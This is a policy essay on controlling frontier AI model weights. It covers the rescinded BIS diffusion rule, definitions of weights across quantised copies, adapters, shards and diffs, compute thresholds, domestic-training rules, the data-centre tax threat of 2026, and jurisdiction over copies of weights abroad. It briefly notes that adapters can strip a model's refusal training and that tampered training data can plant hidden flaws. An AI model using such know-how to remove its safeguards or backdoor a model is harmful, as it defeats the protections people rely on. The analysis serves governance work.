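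BIS argued that a single diversion could be disastrous, since a terrorist group with the weights might have the model's full abilities permanently. It also argued that people with the weights can more easily remove the developer's safeguards. If that is right, refusing licences was proportionate even if most applicants were honest. But the argument depends on what the particular model can do, and the rule would have applied it to every model above a threshold set in advance.

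### Dropped, but not repealed

BIS announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule, so no company ever had to obtain a licence under 4E091. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's bulletin *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS also said it would formalise the rescission with a notice in the Federal Register and later issue a replacement.

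The government rescinded the rule in practice, and people usually describe it as rescinded, but telling an agency's staff to ignore a regulation does not remove it from the law. BIS would have to publish another document deleting or replacing the text, and it evidently planned to. The Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) links to an entry in the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The docket, which received 67 public comments, is titled "Redesigned Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion".

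Nevertheless, the exception was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 7 August 2026, nearly 15 months after the announcement. The online text, eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, still referred to ECCN 4E091 and showed no amendment after January 2025. The exception would be pointless if 4E091 were no longer on the control list, so that listing probably remained too. When BIS restricted two American models in June 2026, it wrote to one company instead of enforcing 4E091.

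For a developer that sends weights to Dublin or São Paulo today, non-enforcement differs from repeal mostly in the risk it leaves. The developer need not fear a penalty under the weights provisions as long as the policy of May 2025 holds. But if the text is still there, BIS could begin to enforce it by changing its instructions to its own officials, without writing a new rule. A developer then penalised for a copy it sent while the policy held would have a strong argument that it had relied on the government's public statement, but it might have to make that argument in court.

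## What exactly counts as the weights?

To work out whether it needs a licence to copy a file to Dublin, a developer must first know whether the file contains the weights of a covered model. American rules and bills usually try to settle this by defining both weights and the models covered. These definitions suit the finished file that a developer loads onto its servers, but they are harder to apply to the checkpoints, compressed copies, add-ons and fragments it also produces. Some of these would be as useful to a thief as the finished file.

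### What the texts say

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". It required the Commerce Department to make companies report who owned and who possessed the weights of "dual-use foundation models". These were models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as designing biological weapons. Until Commerce had written a more technical test, the reporting requirement was to apply to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

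The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. Congress, defines weights more narrowly, as numbers in a frontier model that were adjusted by training. The training requirement usefully excludes constants that an engineer typed in by hand, which the executive order arguably included. The bill sets no minimum number of parameters and does not require that the model be dangerous. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

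The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, already uses the same threshold and nearly the same wording. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

All these definitions describe a single number. Read literally, one number out of a trillion is a model weight, though it is useless on its own, and none of the texts specifies how many numbers a person must take to have taken the model. The definitions also don't mention unfinished or altered models. The *Glossary* from the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, adds that there are several types of weights, including those of the pretrained model, intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned versions. But the glossary is not binding, and it leaves out compressed copies and fragments.

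### One model, many files

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored at 16 bits (two bytes). To serve it more cheaply, the developer can quantise it to 4 bits, rounding each parameter to one of 16 levels, usually with a scale factor shared by a group of neighbouring parameters. This shrinks the file to about 0.5 terabytes. The two files have almost no bytes in common, but the smaller one often performs nearly as well. Moonshot considers 4 bits good enough for most of Kimi K3.

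A rule that identified the model by its file would therefore fail. Such a rule might list the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, but changing one of the trillion numbers produces a different hash. A size limit of one terabyte would cover the 16-bit copy but not the 4-bit one. A holder can also disguise the file without compressing it or reducing the model's quality. The units within a layer have no natural order, so a short program can shuffle them and rearrange the connections to match. This moves most of the numbers, but the model gives the same answers as before, apart from tiny rounding differences.

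Counting parameters works better than measuring file size, because quantising leaves the count unchanged. Pruning lowers the count by removing connections that contribute little, and the developer may then retrain the model briefly to repair the damage. But getting a trillion-parameter model below the executive order's "tens of billions" would mean removing more than 98 per cent of its parameters, which would probably leave a much worse model.

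In principle, a threshold based on training computation still covers a model whose weights have been rounded, shuffled or pruned, because these changes do not alter how much computation was used to train it. Someone could argue that rounded weights are no longer the ones that training produced, which is presumably why BIS expressly mentioned quantised versions in its rule on models trained abroad. The threshold is harder to apply in practice, because a customs officer or cloud operator who finds an unlabelled file can count its parameters but cannot tell from the file how many operations went into training the model.

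Checkpoints show another difficulty with defining weights by their training history. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and saves a checkpoint after 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The checkpoint falls just below the threshold, so its numbers are not yet "model weights" under the FRONTIER Act's wording, although 90 per cent of the planned computation is done. A recipient could finish the run with the remaining tenth, or might find the model good enough as it is. Executive Order 14110 was better on this point because its main definition included models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous, and it required reports on planned training as well as finished models.

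For a fine-tuned version, deciding who is responsible for the weights is a bigger problem than deciding whether they count. If a start-up fine-tunes a frontier model that it holds lawfully, the FRONTIER Act counts the original training run towards the total, so the result is a frontier model however little the start-up added. But the duty to protect weights falls only on large developers, meaning those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up below either threshold would hold frontier weights with no duty under the bill to secure them. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a privately drafted bill (Ball, 2025), makes anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights the developer of the new version, which at least identifies the holder. But its duty to publish a security framework also starts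 at $1 billion of spending. That threshold may be sensible for paperwork, but the weights are just as useful to a thief when the company holding them is too small for the rule.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. This threshold helps to decide when a new model needs new safety tests, but it doesn't help much with custody, because a lightly fine-tuned copy contains nearly everything that made the original worth protecting.

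### Adapters, differences and shards

Developers often fine-tune without changing the original file at all. They train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the software combines with the model's own. In the commonest method, the adapter to a large matrix (a table of weights) consists of two thin matrices, whose product is a full-sized table of corrections:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is the original matrix and W′ is the corrected one. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67,108,864 numbers. With an adapter of rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together B and A contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as W. At 16 bits per number, W takes up 134 megabytes and the adapter about half a megabyte.

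Sending an adapter alone doesn't seem equivalent to exporting the model, but it can give the recipient an ability that the rule was meant to withhold. The adapter's numbers do fit the usual definition of weights once someone installs them, since training adjusted them and they help determine the output. But a recipient who doesn't have the original weights, W, receives only a list of corrections to them. If the recipient does have W, the adapter could turn a general model into a specialist in finding software flaws, or remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The sender would therefore have to find out what the recipient already holds.

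Treating adapters below a certain size as harmless would not work well either. An adapter's size depends on its rank, which the developer chooses. At rank 4,096, the adapter in this example has exactly as many numbers as the matrix it corrects. A small adapter that removes a model's refusals may also be more dangerous than a large one that teaches the model to write in Portuguese.

A file containing only the differences between two versions of a model can amount to the whole model. If a developer publishes version 1 and keeps version 2 private, it can subtract the weights of version 1 from those of version 2, number by number, provided they have the same architecture. Anyone who downloads version 1 can then add the differences to get version 2 exactly. The file of differences cannot run as a model, so a lawyer might say that it contains no parameters "within an AI model". A rule that ignored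 such files would leave a large loophole, but treating every one as a covered model would control many files that are useless to their recipients.

Splitting the file raises the same problem in a simpler form. Developers routinely store large models in shards because one huge file is awkward to handle. The 2-terabyte model could be split into 100 shards of 20 gigabytes each. Every number in a shard is a weight under the literal definitions, yet one shard alone can't be used to answer questions. If a rule ignored single shards, a developer could send all 100 by different routes and claim never to have sent the model. American banking law forbids people from splitting up cash deposits to stay below the reporting limit. Similarly, an export rule could add up the shards that reach recipients who are working together. It would also have to cover incomplete sets, because someone with 99 of the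 shards might be able to retrain the missing part.

Unlike a single shard, an encrypted copy contains the entire model, but none of its numbers can be used without the key. Whether to count it as the weights therefore depends mostly on who holds or could obtain the key.

Merged models are hard to measure against a compute threshold because they combine several training runs. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and makes two specialists from it, using 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> on each. It then averages their weights, much as K2-Horizon's developers merged theirs. Each specialist took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, including the base model's, which is below the threshold. Adding the two totals gives 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but this counts the base model twice. Counting it once gives 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, just above the threshold. This is probably the best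 reading of the FRONTIER Act, though the bill does not mention merging. If one of the specialists came from another company, the developer might not know the figure.

### Does training computation still pick out the dangerous models?

The case for a computation threshold is strongest before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to run, so it can check whether a rule will apply before it chooses a data centre. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why regulators liked this approach. When developers pretrain larger models on more data, the models' errors fall at a fairly predictable rate, and models with lower error have tended to be more useful. Very large training runs also need chips and power that only a few companies can afford. A threshold could therefore cover only those companies.

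Caputo objects that a model's abilities now depend on much besides pretraining. He cited reports that leading developers were disappointed with their latest large runs, perhaps because good training text was running short. He acknowledged that others disagreed, and models have improved a great deal since. But his argument requires only that developers can also improve a model in ways that the threshold counts badly or not at all, whether or not pretraining has reached a limit.

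Later training is the easiest of these to deal with, because the FRONTIER Act and SB 53 add it to the total. The only difficulty is practical, since the total may be hard to calculate when several companies have worked on the model.

Inference-time computation is harder. Many current models can work through a problem at length before answering, and the same weights often produce better results with more time. Caputo thinks the EU's phrase about cumulative computation used for training would have to be "stretched quite far" to include this. Including it would also be strange in a rule about weights, because the extra computation happens after the file has left and varies with each question. A terrorist group with one server and a state with a hundred thousand chips could hold identical files and get very different results. No single number attached to the file can measure that difference,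 though a licence could take the recipient's computing power into account.

Efficiency gains weaken a fixed threshold over time. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2027, and a developer could build an equally dangerous model well below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would review the threshold at least every two years and take efficiency into account, but could only raise it. This limit is presumably meant to stop officials from extending the rules to smaller companies. It protects start-ups, and raising the threshold keeps ordinary models out of the rules as large training runs become common, but if a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, officials could not cover it without a new law. The lapsed Senate bill of 2024 was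 more flexible, because the Commerce Department would have recommended changes to Congress every two years based on what models could do.

Executive Order 14110 set its computation threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, which shows how poorly a single figure fits every subject. A computation threshold is still useful as an early warning that a model deserves attention. If it is the only test for which files may leave the country, it will miss some dangerous models and catch more and more harmless ones.

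### Testing, naming and comparing

Testing a model's abilities comes closer to what worries governments. The Trump administration took this approach in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies were to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities by 1 August, and a model's result would decide whether it was a "covered frontier model", a term the order did not define. The order asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order bars reading any of its provisions as authorizing compulsory licensing. Designating a model therefore does not limit where its weights may go.

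Keeping the test secret makes it harder to fool but also harder to check. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that academics, journalists and smaller companies cannot know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Developers without security clearance, she adds, may not know either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the models first and leave the final decision to the agencies.

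For a custody rule, timing is probably a bigger problem than secrecy. Officials cannot fully test a model before it exists, so a capability test comes too late to decide where a developer may train it. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and how much computation they allow. A model that fails a hacking test in June may pass in September because someone has written better tools for it, even if its weights haven't changed, and by then copies may be in a dozen countries. A test of cyber abilities would also miss a model whose main danger was in biology.

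Naming models gives everyone the most certainty. When BIS restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic did not have to count operations or guess at a classified score. A cloud operator in Dublin could also check a customer's model against a published list without knowing how officials had chosen the names. But names are easy to change, and officials can list only the models they know about. Listing an unannounced model would reveal its existence. Officials also have to specify how the list applies to fine-tuned versions, or a developer could escape it by making a small change and releasing the model under another name.

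A useful test is functional equivalence, under which a file would count as the weights of a listed model if someone could use it, with modest extra effort, to do substantially what that model does. A 4-bit copy would count, and so would a checkpoint from late in training. A file containing only the differences between two versions would count if the recipient could get the earlier version, but a single shard of the weights would not. The rule would need figures for "modest" and "substantially", perhaps a tenth of the original training computation and a small loss on a set of benchmarks. These figures would be somewhat arbitrary, but less so than a threshold based on file size.

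A file should count as a copy of a listed model's weights only if it derives from them as well as matching the model's ability. If equal ability were enough, a company that independently trained an equally good model would be treated as having copied its competitor's. Derivation could be hard to prove if a thief had retrained the model heavily. The requirement would also leave open what to do about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers without having its weights.

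The stronger objection is that exporters face serious penalties and ought to know in advance what the law forbids. A test that depends on benchmarks and the recipient's other files is less predictable than a threshold number of operations. BIS could reduce the uncertainty by giving binding opinions before a transfer. Most transfers would not need one, since a developer copying its own flagship model to Dublin, for example, knows what it is copying. For deciding which files to control, a list of named models with an equivalence test for derivatives seems better than a computation threshold. The threshold would still be needed for models whose training is unfinished.

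### Code, data and methods

A thief who cannot get the weights might try to steal what is needed to reproduce them. The security conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule therefore required data centres to put "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the same top security category as the weights. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, since its cybersecurity clause mentions only weights that are not public. Ball would have large developers explain how they secure "sensitive artifacts" as well, and how they track where their data and code came from.

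Stolen weights give the thief one finished model straight away, whereas stolen methods help only someone who can pay for chips and a long training run. A rival state or company is much more likely to be able to do that than a terrorist group. But methods can improve every model the rival trains afterwards, so for a government worried about losing a national lead, they may be worth more than weights that will be out of date in a year.

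The same rule should not necessarily cover both weights and methods. Methods can leak in a conversation, so keeping them in the country as strictly as weights would mean restricting publication, foreign hiring and travel. That would do serious damage to a field that has grown through open research. Ordinary trade-secret law and good security for internal documents would do less damage but also prevent fewer leaks.

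Training data is bulky and mostly less secret. Caputo reports that leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of plain text, much of it from the internet. Keeping this text in the country would achieve little, because anyone can collect much of it again. The parts worth guarding are those that a developer paid experts to write or made with its own models. Tampering may be a greater danger than theft for the rest of the data and for the training code, because someone who alters them could plant a hidden flaw in the finished model. Executive Order 14110 called for companies to report how they protected the integrity of training against sophisticated attackers, and a developer can provide that protection in any country where it controls who has access.

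## Can a law require that a model be trained at home?

A law could require developers to carry out frontier training runs inside the country. A government might prefer this to regulating finished weights, which are easy to copy and hard to define. A frontier training run uses so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. But one run can take place in several countries at once, so the law would have to specify which part of the work must be done in the country.

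### Where does a training run happen?

Suppose a developer pretrains a model at two sites, in Texas and Alberta. In a common arrangement, each site holds a complete copy of the weights and processes different text. Each site calculates an update to the weights, the sites exchange and average their updates, and both apply the average to their copies. If the Alberta site has a third of the chips, it does about a third of the work, but it holds the entire model throughout.

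The developer could instead put the lower half of the network's layers in Texas and the upper half in Alberta. The Texas site would send its intermediate results to the Alberta site, which would send back the gradients used to update the Texas layers. Neither site would have a complete copy of the weights until someone combined the halves in a checkpoint. Training this way is slow over long distances because each site has to keep waiting for the other's results, so developers are unlikely to try it across an ocean.

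Later stages of training are easier to move to another country. A developer can pretrain a model in Texas and fine-tune it in Tokyo, and the finished file need not contain any record of where either stage took place.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest stage to spread across borders. The machines that update the weights can stay in Texas and keep sending the full new weights to inference machines abroad, which generate attempts at the training tasks. Sending a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes just under three minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The attempts sent back are much smaller because they are mostly text. The delay is tolerable because generating a long attempt can itself take many minutes. A developer whose foreign inference chips stand idle overnight has a good reason to use them for reinforcement learning.

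A developer can also send some of this work abroad without sending the model. When a model is trained on programming tasks, ordinary computers run and test the code it writes. Those computers could be in India while every copy of the weights stays in Texas, with only code and test results crossing the border.

### One run, three answers

Suppose an American developer uses 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to pretrain a model in Texas and then another 10<sup>26</sup> for reinforcement learning. Of those 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> generate the model's attempts at tasks and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> update its weights. The developer also updates the weights in Texas, but machines in Brazil generate three-quarters of the attempts.

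| Work | Operations in Texas | Operations in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 0 |
| Generating attempts | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Updating the weights | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0 |
| Total | 4.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

If the test is where machines compute the updates, the developer trained the model entirely at home. If the test is where most of the operations run, it also complied, because 88 per cent of them ran in Texas. But if the test is where any full copy of the weights is held, it trained the model partly in Brazil, because every group of machines there held one.

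The result of the majority test also depends on what the government counts. If it applies the test to each stage separately, the developer fails, because 60 per cent of the reinforcement learning ran in Brazil. Counting chip time instead of operations also raises Brazil's share, because a chip usually performs fewer operations per hour when generating text than when training. If it performs a quarter as many, Brazil accounts for about a third of the chip time. The developer might argue that the attempts are training data and that generating them is only preparation, which the January 2025 rule left out of its count of operations. None of the training would then have happened in Brazil.

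The majority test becomes less predictable as reinforcement learning grows. If the two stages swapped sizes, with everything else in proportion, 48 per cent of the operations would run in Brazil. If Brazil then generated all the attempts, its share would rise to 64 per cent, although every update would still happen in Texas.

The best test depends on what the government wants. To prevent seizure or theft, it needs the full-copy test, because the Brazilian authorities could take the current weights from a machine that has never computed an update. The developer would also have to keep copies at home after training, or the authorities could wait and take the finished model. To be able to halt a model's development, the government mainly needs the updates to happen at home. Cutting the power in Texas would then stop the model improving, though the copies in Brazil would still run. If the government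 wants investment and jobs, chip time is probably the best measure, because it corresponds most closely to the buildings and power plants that developers pay for.

### The limits in the January 2025 rule

BIS's January 2025 guidelines for validated end users were the closest American regulation came to a rule on where models must be trained. They applied only to data centre operators that sought this status. They banned training a covered model "in whole or in part" outside the listed countries (BIS, *AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). On its own, that wording would probably have ruled out the Brazilian machines in the example.

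However, reinforcement learning in the example takes exactly 25 per cent of the operations used for pretraining, the limit the same paragraph set for fine-tuning abroad. If it counts as fine-tuning, the developer could have done all of it in Brazil, provided the data centre met the conditions for storing weights. The paragraph doesn't define fine-tuning or say whether several rounds should be added together. A percentage limit also allows more foreign work as models grow. After 10<sup>27</sup> operations of pretraining, a developer could have done another 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in Brazil, two and a half times the threshold for a covered model.

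Separate limits applied to how much computing capacity a company could hold abroad. A company headquartered in the United States or a listed ally could apply for "universal" status, which let it build in many countries under one authorisation. In return, it could have no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one unlisted country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. An American company with a million H100 chips would have had to keep 500,000 at home and could have put up to 250,000 in unlisted countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them. It would have needed at least four unlisted countries to use its full allowance.

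BIS would instead have capped operators that sought approval one country at a time, letting each hold the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027.

These limits would have kept much of the industry at home, but they did not determine where a company trained its models. An American company could have used its domestic chips to serve customers and trained its largest model on chips in Norway and Japan. The shares also counted only chips owned by a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so a developer that rented all its chips had no share to keep at home, and the limit applied to its cloud operator instead.

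BIS never enforced these limits. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an interim final rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 formally rescinds the whole framework, including the controls on weights.

### Ban, tax, licence or subsidy

A ban on training frontier models abroad would give the government the most certainty, if it defined training well, but it would also be the least flexible option. A developer that could not get enough electricity at home would have to wait or train a smaller model, even if a close ally had a secure site ready. If officials could make exceptions, the ban would in practice become a licensing system.

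A licence condition can be more precise. BIS could allow a company to send chips to Brazil provided that nobody trains a frontier model on them, and relax the condition for an operator with good security. BIS already has licensing staff and penalties. But companies would depend on officials' discretion, and somebody would have to check how the chips were used after they arrived. An inspector can count chips in a building, but telling training from inference requires logs or monitoring equipment that the operator could tamper with.

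A tax lets companies decide whether a foreign site is worth the extra cost. That makes sense if the government wants revenue or domestic investment, but it's a poor way to protect weights, because a foreign government can seize a copy just as easily after the developer has paid tax on it. A 20 per cent tax on a training run that cost as much as Grok 4's would come to $98 million, which a rich developer might well pay. A tax on building data centres wouldn't apply to a developer that rented chips from a Norwegian company.

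Subsidies and faster permits don't force anyone to train at home, so officials don't have to define what counts as training. President Trump took this approach in July 2025 when he ordered three departments to authorise data centres on suitable federal land, alongside financial support and quicker permits, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The government may pay for projects that companies would have built anyway, and a company can accept the help and still train abroad.

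Requiring companies to keep a share of their capacity at home is stricter than a subsidy but looser than a ban. A company can expand abroad as long as it also expands at home, so the rule can't keep any particular model in the country. A licence condition covering both where a model is trained and where copies are held seems the best of these instruments for protecting weights. I expect subsidies and permits to contribute most to keeping the industry at home, with the least legal risk.

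### The threat of November 2026

At a White House news conference on 20 November 2026, Trump said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He then said they could, but that the government would put "a tremendous tax on them". Mollman (2026) reported in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he admitted he had not yet told his officials. He gave no tax rate or starting date, and Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’* noted that he had not said whether existing sites would be affected.

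Trump's one example was a project in Finland by a company he did not name, according to *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026). Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in four sites there. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which Trump's Commerce Department had abandoned as too burdensome, listed Finland as an ally, so Google could have built there as long as it kept at least half of its capacity in the United States. Trump's threat was therefore stricter than the Biden rule on this point.

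No legal measure to carry out the threat had been reported by 26 November, when The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* still described it as a threat. The White House's summary of the news conference didn't explain how a restriction would work, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department would normally help to design a tax, said two days after the news conference that he hadn't spoken to the president about it.

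Only Congress can impose a federal tax, as Bragg notes in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) adds that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Some of them might support taxing technology companies, but probably not to bring more data centres to American towns.

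Emergency powers look like a doubtful substitute. According to Israel National News' *Heading toward a trade war?*, the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the administration had improperly used an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs. The case was about tariffs, so it does not settle whether the president could use the same law to forbid construction abroad.

BIS could act without Congress by refusing to license chips for American data centres overseas. The January 2025 rule set a precedent by requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS would have to explain how an American-owned site in Finland threatens national security or foreign policy. Its rule of 16 November 2026, issued four days before Trump threatened to stop American companies from building abroad, instead gives those companies an advantage over foreign competitors in five countries. Legal 500 reports that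 the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet certain reporting requirements.

Trump's stated reason was that "China will take all of them". He may have meant that Chinese companies could rent the chips, which the rule of 16 November already addresses. He may instead have been worried about seizure, but Finland is an odd example of that risk.

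Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was open to discussing a narrower version that would keep the training of the most advanced models in America, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*. He said that most data centres provide cloud services and have to be near their customers. That distinction is sound, though Microsoft has an obvious interest in it because it sells those services. But Smith exaggerates how much chatbots need local machines. A signal can travel from Helsinki to New Jersey and back in roughly 70 milliseconds, which hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds to write. The delay matters much more for video games, and a law that requires a company to process its data in Europe applies however fast the connection is.

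### Is there enough power, and will the neighbours agree?

Complying with a rule that covered only frontier training would take little electricity. The training run in the example takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Completing it in three months would take about 200 megawatts, assuming the same efficiency for H100 chips as earlier and the electricity use per chip-hour implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The Institute for Progress expected all AI data centres to add 130 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which is about 650 times as much.

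Developers also need power for experiments and other training besides the final run. If five developers each used ten times as much power for this work as for the final run, together they would need about 10 gigawatts. That is a third of the growth the institute expected in American power generation, though some of the capacity already exists. Keeping frontier training at home therefore seems feasible, if expensive. Bringing home every data centre that American companies want to build abroad would be much harder.

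Local opposition may limit construction before fuel supply does. In Ballotpedia's counts, reported by Bragg and IBTimes UK, voters favoured limits on data centres in all but one of more than 50 local ballot measures in 2026. These votes probably overstate national opposition, since such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But Fakti's *Trump threatens ‘huge tax’ on data centers abroad* reports that about six in ten Americans in an AP-NORC poll supported limiting the number of new data centres, and that about three-quarters of voters in an AP election survey opposed a new one in their own community. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* puts the number of local moratoriums above 500.

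Federal support does not remove this obstacle. CP24's *Trump keeps embracing data centres even as they become toxic* (2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas celebrated a $40 billion Google investment in 2025. After attacks from his election opponent, he promised to end a sales tax exemption and to delay projects for a review of their energy use. A data centre on federal land may need fewer local permits, but it still needs a grid connection, and its neighbours may still blame it for their electricity bills.

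Trump says communities should bargain for money instead of refusing, and the idea has some merit. Tom's Hardware reports that New York State has recommended that municipalities ask for $1 million of community investment per megawatt. For a 200-megawatt training site, that would be $200 million, which a developer could spread over several training runs. Large technology companies have also voluntarily committed to pay for the new generation and grid improvements that their data centres need. Money is less likely to persuade people whose main worry is water, noise or AI itself.

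If the bargaining fails, a strict ban on building abroad would leave American developers with less computing capacity, while foreign companies could keep building. The National quotes the head of a Saudi cooling company as saying that restrictions on his American competitors would be "fantastic news for us". A government short of electricity at home would do better to reserve it for frontier training and allow other work abroad.

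## Which country's law reaches a copy of the weights?

If a developer keeps copies of its weights abroad, more than one government can claim authority over them. One may base its claim on the building where they are held, another on the companies that own and run the machines, and another on the chips or the staff. Several claims can be valid at once, so a copy abroad is rarely subject to only one country's law.

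### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state may make rules for its own citizens and companies anywhere, but its police may not act in another state's territory without permission. An international court stated this limit in the *Lotus* case in 1927. The United States can therefore forbid an American developer to keep weights in Dubai, but it cannot send marshals there to switch off the machines. It has to enforce the rule at home, by fining the developer, prosecuting its directors or refusing it export licences.

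Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to data centres in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* They write that whether a government's claim gives it actual control depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

### Grounds for a claim

The state where a copy of the weights is held has the strongest claim, because it can make rules for everything in the building and send police to enforce them. International law also lets a state claim authority over acts abroad that have substantial effects at home. If someone used a model hosted in Dubai to attack a German hospital's computers, Germany could claim jurisdiction over the attack, but this would hardly entitle it to the copy of the weights.

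A developer's state of nationality can give it orders about copies of the weights held anywhere. A foreign subsidiary normally has the nationality of the country where it is registered, but the parent's home state can order the parent to use its control over the subsidiary.

A state can reach a model through the cloud operator's nationality, even if the model has no other connection to that state. If a French developer rents machines in Paris from an American operator, the US government can give the operator orders about those machines. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* cites the American CLOUD Act and China's National Intelligence Law as laws that "follow the provider rather than the data". The Chinese law obliges Chinese companies to help with state intelligence work, even abroad.

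**The origin of the chips.** The United States claims authority over certain chips even after a foreign buyer has installed them, and in January 2025 it used a foreign direct product rule to extend that claim to weights trained on them. Other governments have long disputed such claims. When President Reagan tried in 1982 to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community objected that goods have no nationality. The chips still give the United States a lot of influence. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information. But a buyer that breaks its licence conditions can keep using the chips it already has, so refusing to sell it more is a slow way to stop a running model.

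**The nationality of the staff** matters because a state can also make rules for its citizens who work abroad. In October 2022, BIS required Americans anywhere to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip factories. Nationality also matters under the American deemed export rule. An engineer who can log in to the machines could face demands from their own government, whoever employs them.

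### One copy in the Gulf

Suppose an American developer serves a closed-weight model from a data centre in a Gulf state. A local company owns the building and the servers, which contain American chips. An American cloud operator runs the machines through a local subsidiary, and one of its engineers on site is Indian.

OpenAI's Stargate UAE involves a similar mix of companies. *The Sovereign AI Stack*, by the newsletter writer shanakaanslemperera, describes it as a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, developed with the local company G42 and with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

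In the invented case, the governments could give the following orders, assuming that their own laws provide the necessary powers.

| Government | Whom it can order | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The developer | Stop serving the model there; delete the copy; hand over another copy from Texas |
| United States | The operator's parent company | Make the subsidiary cut off users, preserve records or disclose data |
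| United States | The chip supplier | Stop deliveries, repairs and software updates |
| Gulf state | The local owner | Let officials in; keep the power on or cut it; keep the servers in the country |
| Gulf state | The operator's subsidiary and everyone on site | Keep the model running; stop it; help officials copy the weights |
| India | The engineer | Follow Indian law, which India could enforce mainly once the engineer was back in India |

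Many of these orders are compatible. If the US government orders the developer to withdraw the model and the Gulf state has no rule about it, the developer can comply. The orders conflict when one government requires what the other forbids.

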